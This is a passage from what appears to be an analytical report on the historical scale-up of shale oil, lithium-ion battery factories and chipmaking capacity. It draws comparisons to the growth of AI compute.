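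### More rigs, then more oil from each rig

Between 2010 and 2012 the number of oil rigs grew 2.3x, which explains much of the early growth in output. Over the next two years the number of rigs grew only 1.1x, but each rig added more oil than before, so the annual increase in American oil output rose from 0.8 million barrels a day in 2012 to 1.3 million in 2014.

Part of the gain came from faster drilling. Companies began to drill several wells from one site, using rigs that could "walk" to the next well without being taken apart. EIA expected this to raise the number of wells each rig drilled in the Bakken region from 10 in 2012 to 12 in 2013, so that 6% fewer rigs would drill 13% more wells.

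Wells also became more productive, although EIA had assumed that a new Bakken-region well's initial output would fall from 458 barrels a day in 2012 to 414 in 2014 as companies used up the best locations. Initial output instead rose by about 20% between 2012–2014 and 2015–2016 in both the Bakken and the Eagle Ford, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Mixed evidence from shale well decline rates*. The increase came partly from better technology and partly from companies drilling mainly in their best areas after prices fell.

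### Drilling to replace lost output

A shale well produces most of its oil early. In the most productive formations, output typically falls by more than 50% in the first year and another 30% in the second, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Five-year-old wells in the Bakken and the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico were still losing about 17% a year, and those in the Eagle Ford 23.5%. The industry had justified its long-term investments by assuming that the decline would slow to 5–10% a year after about five years.

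Suppose a company drills the same number of wells every year, and each year's new wells start with a combined output of 100 units. Output from those wells falls 50% in the first year, 30% in the second and 20% in every year after that. At the end of the second year, new wells produce 100 units and old ones produce 50, for a total of 150. In the fifth year, the older wells lose 78 units, so 78% of the drilling only replaces lost output and the total grows by about 10%. Eventually the total levels off at 325 units, and all of the drilling replaces lost output.

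The industry calls this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place (Argus Media, *Red Queen effect slows shale growth*). It was already strong in 2012. That year companies drilled about 10,200 wells in the three main oil regions, and EIA's averages imply that these wells produced a combined 2.4 million barrels a day in their first month. Yet national output rose by only 0.8 million barrels a day. Some of the gap arose because wells that opened in December added little to the year's average, but most of it came from the decline in output from wells already in production.

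By 2024 almost all drilling served to replace lost output from existing wells. EIA's *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025) shows that output from existing wells outside Alaska and Hawaii fell from 11.0 to 6.7 million barrels a day during the year. More than 15,000 new wells added 4.4 million barrels a day, so total output rose by only about 0.2 million.

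AI chips also need replacing, but unlike a well, whose output declines over time, a chip keeps nearly the same processing power until it fails or its owner retires it. If chips last L years and the processing power installed each year is m times the previous year's, this year's retirements equal 1/m^L of this year's additions. The table compares chips that last exactly five years with the shale wells in the example, assuming that additions have grown at the same rate for many years.

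| Yearly growth in additions | Share of new shale output that replaces decline | Share of new AI compute that replaces retired chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7x | 21% | 1% |
| 1.5x | 44% | 13% |
| 1.2x | 64% | 40% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Assuming a three-year life instead of a five-year one would raise the replacement share at 2.7x growth only to 5%. Replacement therefore does little to slow the growth of AI compute while additions grow at their 2025 rate, but it takes up a substantial share of additions once growth slows. If investment stopped, installed AI compute would fall by only about 1% in the first year under the table's assumptions, whereas American oil output would fall 34% in a year without new drilling, according to Hart Energy.

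### Shortages of crews, sand, housing and pipelines

Fracturing crews ran short first. In 2010 and 2011, companies often had to leave drilled wells idle while they waited for a crew. Service companies bought more pumps and moved crews from the gas fields, and by 2012 some regions had more crews than work. Sand suppliers opened new mines, many in Wisconsin, and each mine typically took a year or two to open.

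Housing in North Dakota took longer to build. Thousands of workers arrived in small towns, where rents rose sharply and many of them lived in temporary camps or vehicles. Builders were still catching up when the boom ended, so some new apartments opened just as workers were leaving.

Pipelines had the longest lead time. EIA reported that a new interstate pipeline took at least four years to plan, permit and build. In the three years to early 2013, companies added about 815,000 barrels a day of pipeline capacity into Cushing, Oklahoma, the main storage hub, but only 400,000 out of it. Oil piled up there and often sold for $15–20 a barrel less than oil on the coast.

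The first relief from the pipeline shortage came from converting an existing line. In May 2012 the owners of the Seaway pipeline, which had carried imported oil north from the Gulf Coast, reversed its flow. In January 2013 they raised its capacity from 150,000 to 400,000 barrels a day. A new 700,000-barrel-a-day line to the coast was not due until the end of 2013.

Oil companies also turned to trains, because they could build a rail terminal in about a year. American railroads carried about 9,500 carloads of crude oil in 2008 and more than 400,000 in 2013. Tank cars then became scarce too, and buyers waited up to two years for new ones. Rail cost more than pipelines and could be dangerous. In July 2013 a train carrying Bakken oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people.

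None of these shortages stopped the growth, because each had a substitute or eased within a few years. The pipeline shortage mainly lowered the price producers received.

### The price collapse and investors' demands

The benchmark oil price fell from more than $100 a barrel in June 2014 to less than $30 in February 2016. Shale contributed to the fall by adding to a world supply that was growing faster than demand. In November 2014, OPEC, the group of major oil exporters, declined to cut its output.

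Companies cut drilling almost as quickly as they had expanded it. EIA's *Wells drilled since start of 2014 provided nearly half of Lower 48 oil production* (2016) reports that the number of oil rigs fell by about three-quarters, from nearly 1,600 in the fall of 2014 to 413 in February 2016. But tight oil output kept rising until May 2015 and was only 8% below that peak in December, because companies were finishing wells they had already drilled and each new well was producing more. A forecaster who tracked only output would have noticed the bust at least six months late.

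More than 100 North American oil and gas producers filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Their wells kept producing under new owners, as the gas plants had after 2002. But output from shale wells falls so quickly that the oil glut could not last as long as the fiber glut, and drilling recovered once prices rose. By December 2018 tight-oil output was about 7 million barrels a day, according to EIA (2019).

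Investors became more skeptical and less patient, however. The Wall Street Journal described companies that designed wells to produce as much as possible early on, which sped up growth but forced them to drill replacements sooner and raise ever more capital. By the end of the decade, shareholders were pressing them to fund drilling from revenue and pay out more of the profits.

In 2022 oil again averaged about $95 a barrel, but American output grew only about 6%, compared with 15–17% a year from 2012 to 2014. Many executives said openly that they would limit drilling to reward shareholders. Inflation had also reduced what $95 would buy, workers and equipment were scarce, and companies had far more lost output to replace. American output has kept setting records since, but it has grown slowly. In the first half of 2026 it was 2% higher than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's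 *EIA forecasts continued growth in US crude oil production through 2026* (2026).

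## Lithium-ion battery factories since 2015

After finishing its factory, a battery company can spend years learning to make cells it can sell, whereas a shale company can sell oil within months of hiring a rig. Factories must make lithium-ion cells, the rechargeable units inside phones and electric cars, precisely and by the million, so battery makers face some of the same problems as chipmakers.

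### Growth in gigawatt-hours

The industry measures batteries by the energy they can store, and one gigawatt-hour (GWh) is enough for about 15,000 electric cars. The world produced roughly 60 GWh of lithium-ion batteries in 2015, and nearly half went into portable electronics, according to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). A consultancy's figures published in Powertrain International imply about 275 GWh in 2020. The IEA found that the world used six times as many batteries in 2025 as in 2020, which would be about 1,650 GWh.

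Output therefore grew about 1.4x a year in both halves of the decade, doubling roughly every two years. The 2015 figure is approximate, but an error of 10 GWh would change the average annual growth over the ten years by only about 0.02x.

Electric vehicles account for most of the growth. The table compares the batteries they used each year with the nameplate capacity of the world's cell factories, which is what the production lines would make in a year at their designed speed.

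| Year | Batteries in electric vehicles (GWh) | Growth | Nameplate capacity at year-end (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 165 | – | – |
| 2021 | 330 | 2.0x | – |
| 2022 | 550 | 1.7x | about 1,700 |
| 2023 | over 750 | 1.4x | 2,500 |
| 2024 | over 950 | 1.25x | 3,300 |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 1.3x | over 4,000 |

The figures come from the 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the IEA's *Global EV Outlook*. Even in 2021, their fastest year, vehicle batteries grew more slowly than newly installed AI compute did in 2025 (2.7x). Grid storage batteries grew more than 20-fold in five years, or about 1.8x a year, which was faster than vehicle batteries but from a much smaller base.

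### Announced, installed and actual output

A factory's working capacity is what it can make now, which is less than its nameplate capacity if new lines run slowly or produce faulty cells. Its output may be lower still if it has too few orders.

The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* counted 3,400 GWh of installed nameplate capacity. Companies had started construction or made a final investment decision on another 4,200 GWh due by 2030, and had preliminary plans for 1,700 GWh more. A forecaster who added all three would have arrived at 9,300 GWh, more than eight times the roughly 1,100 GWh of batteries that vehicles and grid storage used in 2024.

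Lack of orders explains much of the gap between nameplate capacity and output. China, which has most of the factories, used less than 40% of its cell production capacity in 2023, according to the IEA's *Trends in electric vehicle batteries*. In the United States, inexperience matters more. North American companies, excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, owned over 35% of the country's nameplate capacity in 2025 but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year.

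Worldwide, companies built much of the capacity they had announced. Between the IEA's counts of November 2022 and November 2025, installed capacity more than tripled, while the total of installed and announced capacity rose by almost 20%. Notable cancellations since June 2024 include plants by Freyr, Stellantis, Svolt and Kore Power with a combined capacity of 104 GWh, about 3% of the capacity already installed worldwide. All four were planned for the United States or Germany.

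The capacity added each year grew only about 1.2x to 1.3x annually from 2022 to 2025, though companies with idle production lines had little reason to build faster. Companies added 780 GWh in 2023, over 25% more than in 2022, and a little over 800 GWh in 2024. Estimates for 2025 range from about 1,000 to 1,300 GWh.

### Tesla and Panasonic in Nevada

In early 2014 Tesla announced a battery factory called the Gigafactory. Tesla planned for it to make 35 GWh of cells a year by 2020, more than the world had produced in 2013. Tesla and its partners would invest $4–5 billion and start production in 2017. Panasonic, the Japanese company that already supplied Tesla, would make the cells.

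Mass production of cells began on schedule in January 2017, about three years after the announcement. By then Tesla had brought the 35 GWh target forward to 2018, Fortune (2017) reported. To supply the planned output of the Model 3, Tesla's first mass-market car, the factory would have to make 75 cells a second by mid-2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *2017 Is the Make-or-Break Year for Tesla's Gigafactory*.

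The first serious bottleneck was the automated packaging of finished cells into modules, four of which make up a Model 3 battery pack. Tesla (2017) had told investors in January that more automation would raise yields and reduce scrap. In November Tesla told shareholders that the automated module line was its main production constraint, and it dropped its goal of making 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hitch in Nevada gigafactory slows Tesla Model 3 production*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, blamed a supplier. Panasonic's chief executive acknowledged that workers had to assemble some packs by hand in the meantime, according to The Drive's *Panasonic Forecasts Production Increase at Tesla Gigafactory*.

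Tesla first made 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018. Panasonic's cell lines at Gigafactory 1 were running at about 20 GWh a year that summer, and cells then became the bottleneck. According to InsideEVs' *Panasonic Cell Lines At Gigafactory Limit Tesla Model 3 Production*, Musk said in spring 2019 that the lines had reached only 24 GWh a year, about two-thirds of what Panasonic had promised by the end of March. Musk had an interest in blaming Panasonic, but Electrek's *Tesla Gigafactory 1* (2019) also reported that Panasonic had struggled to reach its target.

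The factory reached roughly 35 GWh around 2020, six years after the announcement and three years after its first cells. Tesla's original schedule was about right, and the accelerated one was about two years too optimistic. Later plans were much too high. Tesla at one point planned to make 105 GWh of cells a year in Nevada, and Panasonic said in December 2019 that it could reach 54 GWh. Panasonic later added one production line, which brought its capacity to about 39 GWh.

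### Why yield rises slowly

Yield is the share of cells fit for sale. To make a cell, machines coat metal foils with a paste of active material, then dry, press and cut them. Other machines wind or stack the foils with a film that keeps them apart, seal them in a case and fill it with a liquid electrolyte. The factory then charges the cell for the first time and stores it for days or weeks before the final tests.

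Losses compound across production steps. If a line has ten steps and 99% of cells pass each one, its yield is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If 97% pass each step, the yield is about 74%.

Engineers have to find the right settings by running the line. Some faults, such as a speck of metal that slowly drains a cell, appear only during storage, by which time the line may have made weeks of cells with the same fault. Even a low fault rate is expensive because production is so fast. The IEA estimates that a 50 GWh factory can make up to 10 million small cylindrical cells a day, so a fault in 1% of them would ruin up to 100,000 cells a day.

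A defective battery cell can catch fire, unlike a slightly defective solar cell, so the maker must scrap it and lose the materials. If making a cell costs c, each good cell costs c divided by the yield, which is 1.1c at a yield of 90% and 2c at 50%. The IEA reports that a battery maker now needs an average yield above 90% to compete.

A factory's output also depends on how fast its lines run:

output = nameplate capacity × share of designed speed × yield

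A 35 GWh factory running at 80% of its designed speed with an 85% yield would make about 24 GWh, as the Nevada factory did in spring 2019. We can't tell from Musk's figure how much of the shortfall came from speed and how much from yield.

Most battery factories can take more than five years from the start of operations to approach their nominal output, according to the IEA. Experienced companies in China appear to be much quicker. A new Beijing factory part-owned by CATL, the world's largest battery maker, was forecast to produce 7.5 GWh, half its eventual capacity, in 2026, its first year, according to SMM's *IEA: Nearly 30% of New Cars Globally Will Be EVs in 2026*. Engineers were still preparing the second production line at the time of the forecast.

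### CATL, BYD and Northvolt

CATL and its Chinese rival BYD now supply over half of the world's electric-vehicle batteries. Both had roots in phone batteries, so they had experienced engineers before electric cars sold in large numbers. Between 2015 and 2019, the Chinese government gave them a protected market by limiting its electric-car subsidies to cars with Chinese-made batteries.

Northvolt, a Swedish company that two former Tesla executives founded in 2016, tried to catch up with established battery makers. It raised about $15 billion and made its first cell at Skellefteå in northern Sweden in December 2021. In 2023 the factory reportedly produced less than 1% of its 16 GWh nameplate capacity. BMW canceled a €2 billion order in June 2024 because of delays. Northvolt filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States that November and for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

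Northvolt had enough money at first and bought much of its equipment from a leading Chinese supplier, but it had little experience running such machines. China has produced over 70% of all the electric-vehicle batteries ever made, according to Balkan Green Energy News, so a Chinese company can staff a new factory with people who have already started up several. Battery machinery makers are also concentrated in China, South Korea and Japan, and their engineers can reach a nearby factory quickly when a line fails. The IEA finds that even experienced companies expand production more slowly in regions that lack such staff and suppliers.

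Northvolt also attempted too much at once. It pursued battery materials and recycling, and planned factories in other countries, before its first factory worked. The IEA names this wide scope among the causes of its failure. Northvolt's low yield kept its costs high while competitors cut prices, so it needed more and more money from investors. CATL, by contrast, earned operating margins of 10–15% every year from 2020 to 2024 and could fund its expansion from profits.

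Northvolt's failure began with its production problems. BMW canceled its order because Northvolt could not deliver on time. A bad market then made it harder to raise the money to fix these problems. Battery pack prices fell 20% in 2024, demand in the European Union stalled, and carmakers were turning to a cheaper type of battery that Northvolt did not make.

CATL and BYD also survived harsh competition. OptimumNano, one of China's largest battery makers in 2017, had collapsed by the end of 2019. Chinese subsidies and suppliers did not guarantee success, but the surviving companies became very efficient. The IEA attributes over 40% of the difference in battery production costs between China and the European Union to China's more efficient manufacturing.

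### The lithium shortage and its end

Lithium was the slowest input to expand in 2021 and 2022. Its price in China rose more than tenfold between the start of 2021 and November 2022. The IEA's *Battery demand for EVs continues to rise* reports that demand exceeded supply in both years even though lithium production had grown 180% since 2017. Production had therefore grown about 1.2x a year, while demand for vehicle batteries grew 2.0x in 2021 and 1.7x in 2022.

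A cell factory takes about one to three years to build. A new lithium mine typically takes four to seven years to plan and build, and well over ten if the company still has to find the deposit. Mining companies were therefore unlikely to end the shortage quickly by opening new mines.

Lithium supply nevertheless caught up with demand in 2023. Some Australian mines had been idled around 2019 because prices were low, and these could restart without years of exploration and construction. Other mines expanded, and Chinese companies quickly developed deposits in Africa. The price fell about 80% during 2023. By early 2025 it was back to its late-2015 level, although demand had grown sixfold.

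The lithium shortage made batteries more expensive but did not stop the industry's growth. Carmakers were willing to pay more for lithium, which was a fairly small part of the cost of a car. The polysilicon shortages had a similar effect on solar panels.

In 2025 the IEA warned that low lithium prices could discourage investment in new mines and lead to another shortage by 2030. By early 2026 the price had more than doubled in a year, partly because demand for grid storage had grown faster than expected and CATL had suspended work at a mine. The price was still about 70% below its 2022 peak. Sodium-ion batteries need no lithium, but factories' capacity to make them was only about 1% of their capacity to make lithium-ion batteries.

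### Battery factories and chip factories

Among the industries described so far, battery manufacturing most resembles chipmaking. Both need expensive, precise machines and experienced staff, and a finished factory in either industry can produce very little at first. A forecaster who counts a factory's full capacity from its opening date may overestimate output for years.

The battery industry's growth of 1.4x a year is weaker evidence about how fast high-technology factories can multiply, because by 2023 the industry had far more factory capacity than it needed and its growth depended mainly on how many electric cars and storage systems people bought.

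Leading-edge chips are much harder to make than battery cells. A fab costs several times the original budget for the Nevada factory and takes longer to bring into production. A wafer goes through about a thousand steps over roughly three months, compared with a few dozen steps over several weeks for a battery cell. If each of a thousand steps ruined 0.1% of chips, only 37% would work. Battery makers, like solar companies, also have many more equipment suppliers than fabs do.

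Chipmakers have an advantage over battery makers because an AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its maker can throw away many faulty dies and still profit. Designers can also sell some partly defective dies in less powerful products. Because TSMC already has decades of experience, CATL's record is a better guide to its expansion than Northvolt's, which is more relevant to governments and new companies that hope to start making advanced chips.

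## How chipmakers answered the shortage of 2020–2023

In late 2020, car factories around the world began to run out of chips. TSMC and the other established chipmakers had experience and money, and over the next two years they spent more on expansion than ever before. World chipmaking capacity still grew by less than 10% a year, and by the time many of the new factories were ready, customers had more chips than they could use.

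### Canceled orders and full fabs

Carmakers cut their chip orders in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed their plants and they expected months of weak sales. People working and studying at home bought more computers and other electronics, and chipmakers used the freed capacity to make chips for those products. Car sales recovered sooner than carmakers expected, and when they tried to reorder, the fabs were full.

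The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, which draws on answers from more than 150 companies in late 2021, gives several other causes. Electric cars and 5G equipment were raising demand before the pandemic, and machines for making older types of chips were already hard to get. Accidents then cut supply. Irwin (2021), in *Semiconductor Shortage to Cost Automakers $110B in 2021*, mentions a fire at an important chip plant, severe weather in Texas and a drought in Taiwan.

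Demand rose moderately. Buyers told the Commerce Department that their median demand for the scarce chips was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. But their median stock of those chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than 5, so a two- or three-week stoppage at an overseas chip plant could close an American factory.

The investment firm Susquehanna tracks chip lead times. The average was 10 to 15 weeks before the pandemic, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023), and peaked at 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief* (2022). The lead time for microcontrollers, the small chips that run things like car windows and brakes, was 35.7 weeks in February 2022, according to SemiMedia's *Bloomberg* (2022).

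A car can contain up to 1,400 chips, and a carmaker often cannot finish it if one is missing. In May 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce auto production by 3.9 million vehicles that year. By September, it had raised the estimate to 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in lost revenue (*Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion*, 2021).

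### What chipmakers could do in weeks, months and years

Chipmakers first put idle machines in their existing fabs to work. A fab can start more wafers this way within weeks, although the finished chips may take another three months. From the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, fabs ran at more than 90% of capacity, which is very high for machines that need regular maintenance. TSMC also got more wafers from the machines it had. In 2021 its shipments rose about 15%, from 12.4 million to 14.2 million wafers, while its capacity grew only 7%, according to TSMC's *2021 Business Overview*. About half of the increase therefore came from using existing fabs more fully or more efficiently, and there was little left to gain after that.

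A foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) can also shift production from one customer to another within a few months. TSMC said in 2021 that it would make about 60% more microcontrollers that year than in 2020. Reallocation gave carmakers more chips and other buyers fewer, and it worked only between products that used the same manufacturing process. Carmakers could not quickly move their orders to another foundry, because their suppliers would have had to redesign the chips for that foundry's process and repeat the safety and reliability tests.

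Adding machines to an existing clean room, the dust-free hall where a fab processes wafers, takes a year or more. During the shortage, the American foundry GlobalFoundries expanded its Singapore campus, breaking ground in 2021 and moving in the first machine in June 2022, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Chip giant GlobalFoundries to create 1,000 jobs in Singapore*. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced the official opening in September 2023, almost 15 months after the building was ready for machines.

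A fab on a new site takes several years to build, so a company that decided on one when the shortage began could not expect to sell chips from it before 2023 or 2024.

### Record spending, few extra wafers

Chipmakers nevertheless increased their capital spending quickly. The Commerce Department cites an industry forecast of almost $150 billion for 2021. Annual spending had never exceeded $115 billion before. Samsung, which makes mostly memory, raised its spending 45% in 2020, according to Knometa Research. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that specializes in older chips, increased its spending from about $1 billion in 2020 to almost $3 billion in 2022.

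The table compares TSMC's spending with the growth of capacity, for TSMC and for the world.

| Year | TSMC capital spending ($ billion) | TSMC capacity growth | TSMC wafers shipped (million) | World capacity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 6% | 12.4 | – |
| 2021 | 30 | 7% | 14.2 | 7.4% |
| 2022 | 36 | 9% | 15.3 | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 30 | 5% (plan) | 12.0 | 5.5% |
| 2024 | 30 | – | 12.9 | 6% |
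| 2025 | 41 | – | 15.0 | 7% |

The figures for TSMC's capacity growth in 2022 and 2023 come from its *2022 Business Overview*, and those for its latest shipments come from TSMC (2026). The world figures come from SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers. They appear in *Global Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach All-Time High* (2022) and in two releases from SEMI (2024). The world figures for 2022, 2024 and 2025 are forecasts.

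TSMC's spending roughly doubled between 2020 and 2022, while its shipments rose 23%. World chipmaking capacity grew about 29% in the four years to the end of 2024, or 1.07x a year. At that rate, capacity would double in about 11 years.

This was barely faster than before the shortage. IC Insights measured average growth of 5.1% a year from 2014 to 2019, and in December 2019 it forecast 5.9% a year for the next five years, according to EDACafe (2019). Dividing the growth multiplier for 2022 by the average for 2014 to 2019 gives an acceleration of about 1.02, whereas Denain and Rivière found 1.4 to 2.2 in their most comparable surges. The comparison is rough because SEMI and IC Insights count different kinds of chip. Knometa, which took over the IC Insights data, put growth in 2021 at about 9%, which would still give an acceleration below 1.04.

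Much of the capacity added in 2021 was probably not a response to the shortage. Before the pandemic, IC Insights had forecast that chipmakers could add as much as 20.8 million wafers of yearly capacity in 2021. They added 18.5 million, according to Flaherty's *Record fab capacity in 2025 with 17 new fabs*. That was a record, but it was less than the forecast, even though buyers wanted more chips than they could get.

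Spending grew much faster than wafer capacity partly because spending pays for additions to capacity. If chipmakers normally add 5% to their capacity each year and then double their additions, capacity still grows only 10%. Some of the money also replaces or upgrades old machines, and a new building paid for in 2022 may not produce wafers until 2024 or later.

The most advanced fabs also cost far more per wafer of yearly capacity. In 2022 TSMC planned to spend about $40 billion on two such fabs in Arizona that would together make a little over 600,000 wafers a year, or about $67,000 per wafer. Its fab for older kinds of chip in Kumamoto, Japan, would cost about $8.6 billion for 660,000 wafers a year, or $13,000 per wafer. Most of TSMC's spending in 2022 was for advanced chips, according to Taipei Times (2022). An advanced wafer holds far more processing power, so a count of wafers understates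 what the money bought.

The delay is especially clear at GlobalFoundries, which does not make the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries (2023) reported that its capital spending rose 73% in 2022 while its wafer shipments rose 4%. Its revenue rose 23%, so it earned about 18% more per wafer, partly because it charged higher prices.

Customers shared some of the risk. In the last quarter of 2021, TSMC received NT$80 billion (about $2.9 billion) in prepayments, a third of what it invested that quarter, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. UMC's customers paid deposits to reserve capacity in its Tainan expansion. In a joint announcement with Qualcomm (2022), GlobalFoundries described long-term agreements as central to its expansion, and General Motors reserved part of GlobalFoundries' New York fab. Makers of polysilicon and gas turbines asked customers for similar commitments.

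### Why old chips attracted little investment

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. The Commerce Department found the worst shortages in microcontrollers, sensors and power-management chips made at old nodes, mostly between 40 and 250 nanometers. AI chips use nodes of about 5 nanometers or less.

Many of the scarce chips came from old fabs that use 200-millimeter wafers, which have less than half the area of the 300-millimeter wafers in modern fabs. SEMI (2022) reported equipment spending at these fabs of $5.3 billion in 2021 and expected it to fall to $4.9 billion in 2022, at the height of the shortage. That was about 5% of all spending on fab equipment. SEMI expected capacity at these fabs to rise 21% over the five years to the end of 2024, or 1.04x a year, slower than the industry as a whole.

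The main problem was cost. The owner of an old fab paid for its machines long ago, so it can sell a microcontroller for a dollar or two and still make a profit. The owner of a new fab would have to recover the construction cost from chips that sell at the same price. It would also need full production for a decade or more, during which customers might redesign their products for a newer node.

Carmakers would have paid many times the normal price for a chip they needed to finish a $40,000 car. But they usually bought chips through parts suppliers and had no contract with the foundry, so no one had committed to paying that price in 2030.

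Some companies did invest in older kinds of chip, but most of the new capacity came too late for the shortage. Texas Instruments, which mainly makes analog chips, raised its capital spending by 279% in 2021, mostly to equip a fab that uses 300-millimeter wafers, according to Knometa Research. SEMI estimated that world capacity for analog chips grew 11% in 2023 and would grow 10% in 2024. Chinese chipmakers, with government funding, were expanding capacity by 12–13% a year.

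### Double ordering and the glut

Chipmakers also had reason to doubt that their orders reflected consumer demand. In a shortage, small changes in consumer purchases can lead to much larger changes in the orders that reach the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a parts supplier uses 100 chips a week. When delivery takes 12 weeks, it needs to keep 1,200 chips on order. If the wait lengthens to 26 weeks over a year, it needs 2,600. It therefore orders 6,600 chips that year (5,200 to use and 1,400 to cover the longer wait), 27% more than it uses. If the wait returns to 12 weeks over the next year, it orders only 3,800. The orders the chipmaker receives fall by 42%, although the supplier has used 100 chips a week throughout.

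After their assembly lines had stopped, buyers wanted larger stocks of chips. Some double-ordered, placing the same order with two distributors and planning to cancel one. TSMC wrote that fear of supply disruption contributed to demand in 2021. Nobody knows how much of the demand was real, and the Commerce Department found that chip producers often could not tell.

Demand for home electronics weakened in the second half of 2022, and customers began to use up their stocks. UMC's revenue fell 10% in the last quarter of the year, according to Display Daily's *UMC Reports Fourth Quarter 2022 Results*, and GlobalFoundries shipped 9% fewer wafers than in the quarter before. A Susquehanna analyst told fDi Intelligence that waiting times shortened mainly because demand fell, though rising supply also contributed.

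TSMC expected to ship 14 to 15 million wafers in 2023. It shipped 12.0 million, 21% fewer than in 2022, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). It had planned capacity for 16 to 17 million that year, so more than a quarter of that capacity was probably idle. Chipmakers delayed some fabs begun in 2022 from 2024 into 2025, Flaherty reports.

The shortage ended at different times for different types of chips. In December 2022 the average wait was still about 24 weeks, and some chips for cars remained scarce well into 2023 while makers of phone and computer chips were cutting production.

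### Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC started one fab in Japan and one in the United States around the time of the shortage, and people often compare them to argue that Japan builds faster.

| | First Arizona fab | First Kumamoto fab |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | 4 nm | 12–28 nm |
| Announcement | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| Start of construction | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| First production target | 2024 | end of 2024 |
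| Volume production | late 2024 | December 2024 |
| Construction to production | about 3½ years | about 2¾ years |

In 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona to 2025 because, it said, it could not find enough skilled workers to install the machines. Its annual report for that year still gave the end of 2025 as the date for Arizona, while Kumamoto remained on schedule. The Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024, roughly meeting its first target despite the announced delay.

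Kumamoto had important advantages. Its older process needs fewer steps and none of the most advanced lithography machines. Sony, a partner in the project, already had a chip plant nearby, and contractors worked around the clock. The Japanese government also agreed early to subsidize the fab, while Congress did not pass the American subsidy law until July 2022, more than a year after work began in Arizona. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the nine-month difference was due to American construction. Even the Kumamoto fab took about three years from announcement to production, longer than the worst of the shortage.

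The second Arizona fab is better evidence that schedules depend on demand as well as on construction. TSMC was building it in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. It later delayed production to 2028. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC said in January 2026 that it would open the fab sooner, with AI customers asking for more chips.

### A larger and longer demand shock

Most chipmakers had good reason to be cautious in 2021. Demand had risen by less than a fifth, some of the orders were duplicates, and a new fab would probably open after the shortage had ended. Growth of 7–9% a year under these conditions is weak evidence of how fast chipmakers could expand if they were sure of selling the output.

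AI companies want far more than 17% extra, and they have wanted it for longer. TSMC expects its revenue from AI chips to grow by more than 50% a year from 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). TSMC can also check orders from its direct customers, the chip designers, against what the final buyers say. Manufacturing Dive reports that cloud companies now ask TSMC directly for capacity.

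Chipmakers have responded more strongly at the nodes that AI uses, but the response has not been dramatic. SEMI (2025) forecast that advanced capacity would grow 69% between 2024 and 2028, or about 14% a year, twice the growth rate it expected for all 300-millimeter fabs. AI chip revenue can grow much faster than capacity because AI takes wafers from other products and each chip becomes more powerful and more expensive.

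TSMC was slow to raise its spending. It invested $40.9 billion in 2025, according to AllMind's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, only 13% more than in 2022, although AI companies had been short of chips since 2023. In January 2026 it budgeted $52–56 billion for the year, a much larger increase. TSMC may have delayed partly because it remembered the glut and partly because it still had spare capacity from it. Shortages of lithography machines, memory chips and packaging also limit what more spending on fabs can achieve.

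TSMC still shipped slightly fewer wafers in 2025 than in 2022, while its revenue grew from $76 billion to $122 billion. Advanced nodes brought in 74% of its wafer revenue, up from 53%. The AI boom filled TSMC's newest fabs without creating a general shortage of wafers, and TSMC cannot easily switch its older fabs to AI chips.

AI companies have the same reasons to order too much as the carmakers did. When chips are scarce, a company that orders twice what it needs may receive just enough. TSMC can therefore learn more about real demand from prepayments and AI chip rental prices than from the size of its order book.

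## What studies of many technologies found about maximum growth rates

The industries described so far grew at rates ranging from about 1.07x a year for chipmaking capacity after 2020 to more than 3x for aircraft output in 1941. Energy researchers have compared many technologies to see whether there is a general limit on growth rates. Plans to limit climate change often assume that clean technologies will grow very fast for decades, and past growth is one of the few ways to check whether that is realistic.

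### Exponential growth, then linear growth

The best-known rule comes from Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on long-term energy scenarios at Shell. In *Nature* in 2009, they proposed that a new energy source grows exponentially, by about 26% a year, until it supplies roughly 1% of the world's energy. After that, its growth is linear (it adds about the same amount each year) until it settles at some share of the market.

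At 26% a year, capacity doubles every three years and grows tenfold in ten. According to Shell's *Growing pains* (2009), a new source took about 30 years to get from the first pilot plants to 1% of world energy when things went well, so 26% is a best-case historical rate rather than an average.

Kramer and Haigh thought growth would slow partly because existing plants last for decades and their owners are reluctant to retire them early. Once a new energy source is large, its growth is mostly limited by how fast old plants wear out. If plants last 25 to 50 years, 2–4% need replacing each year. That matches the growth rate for the linear phase in Napp, Bernie and colleagues (2017), *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis*.

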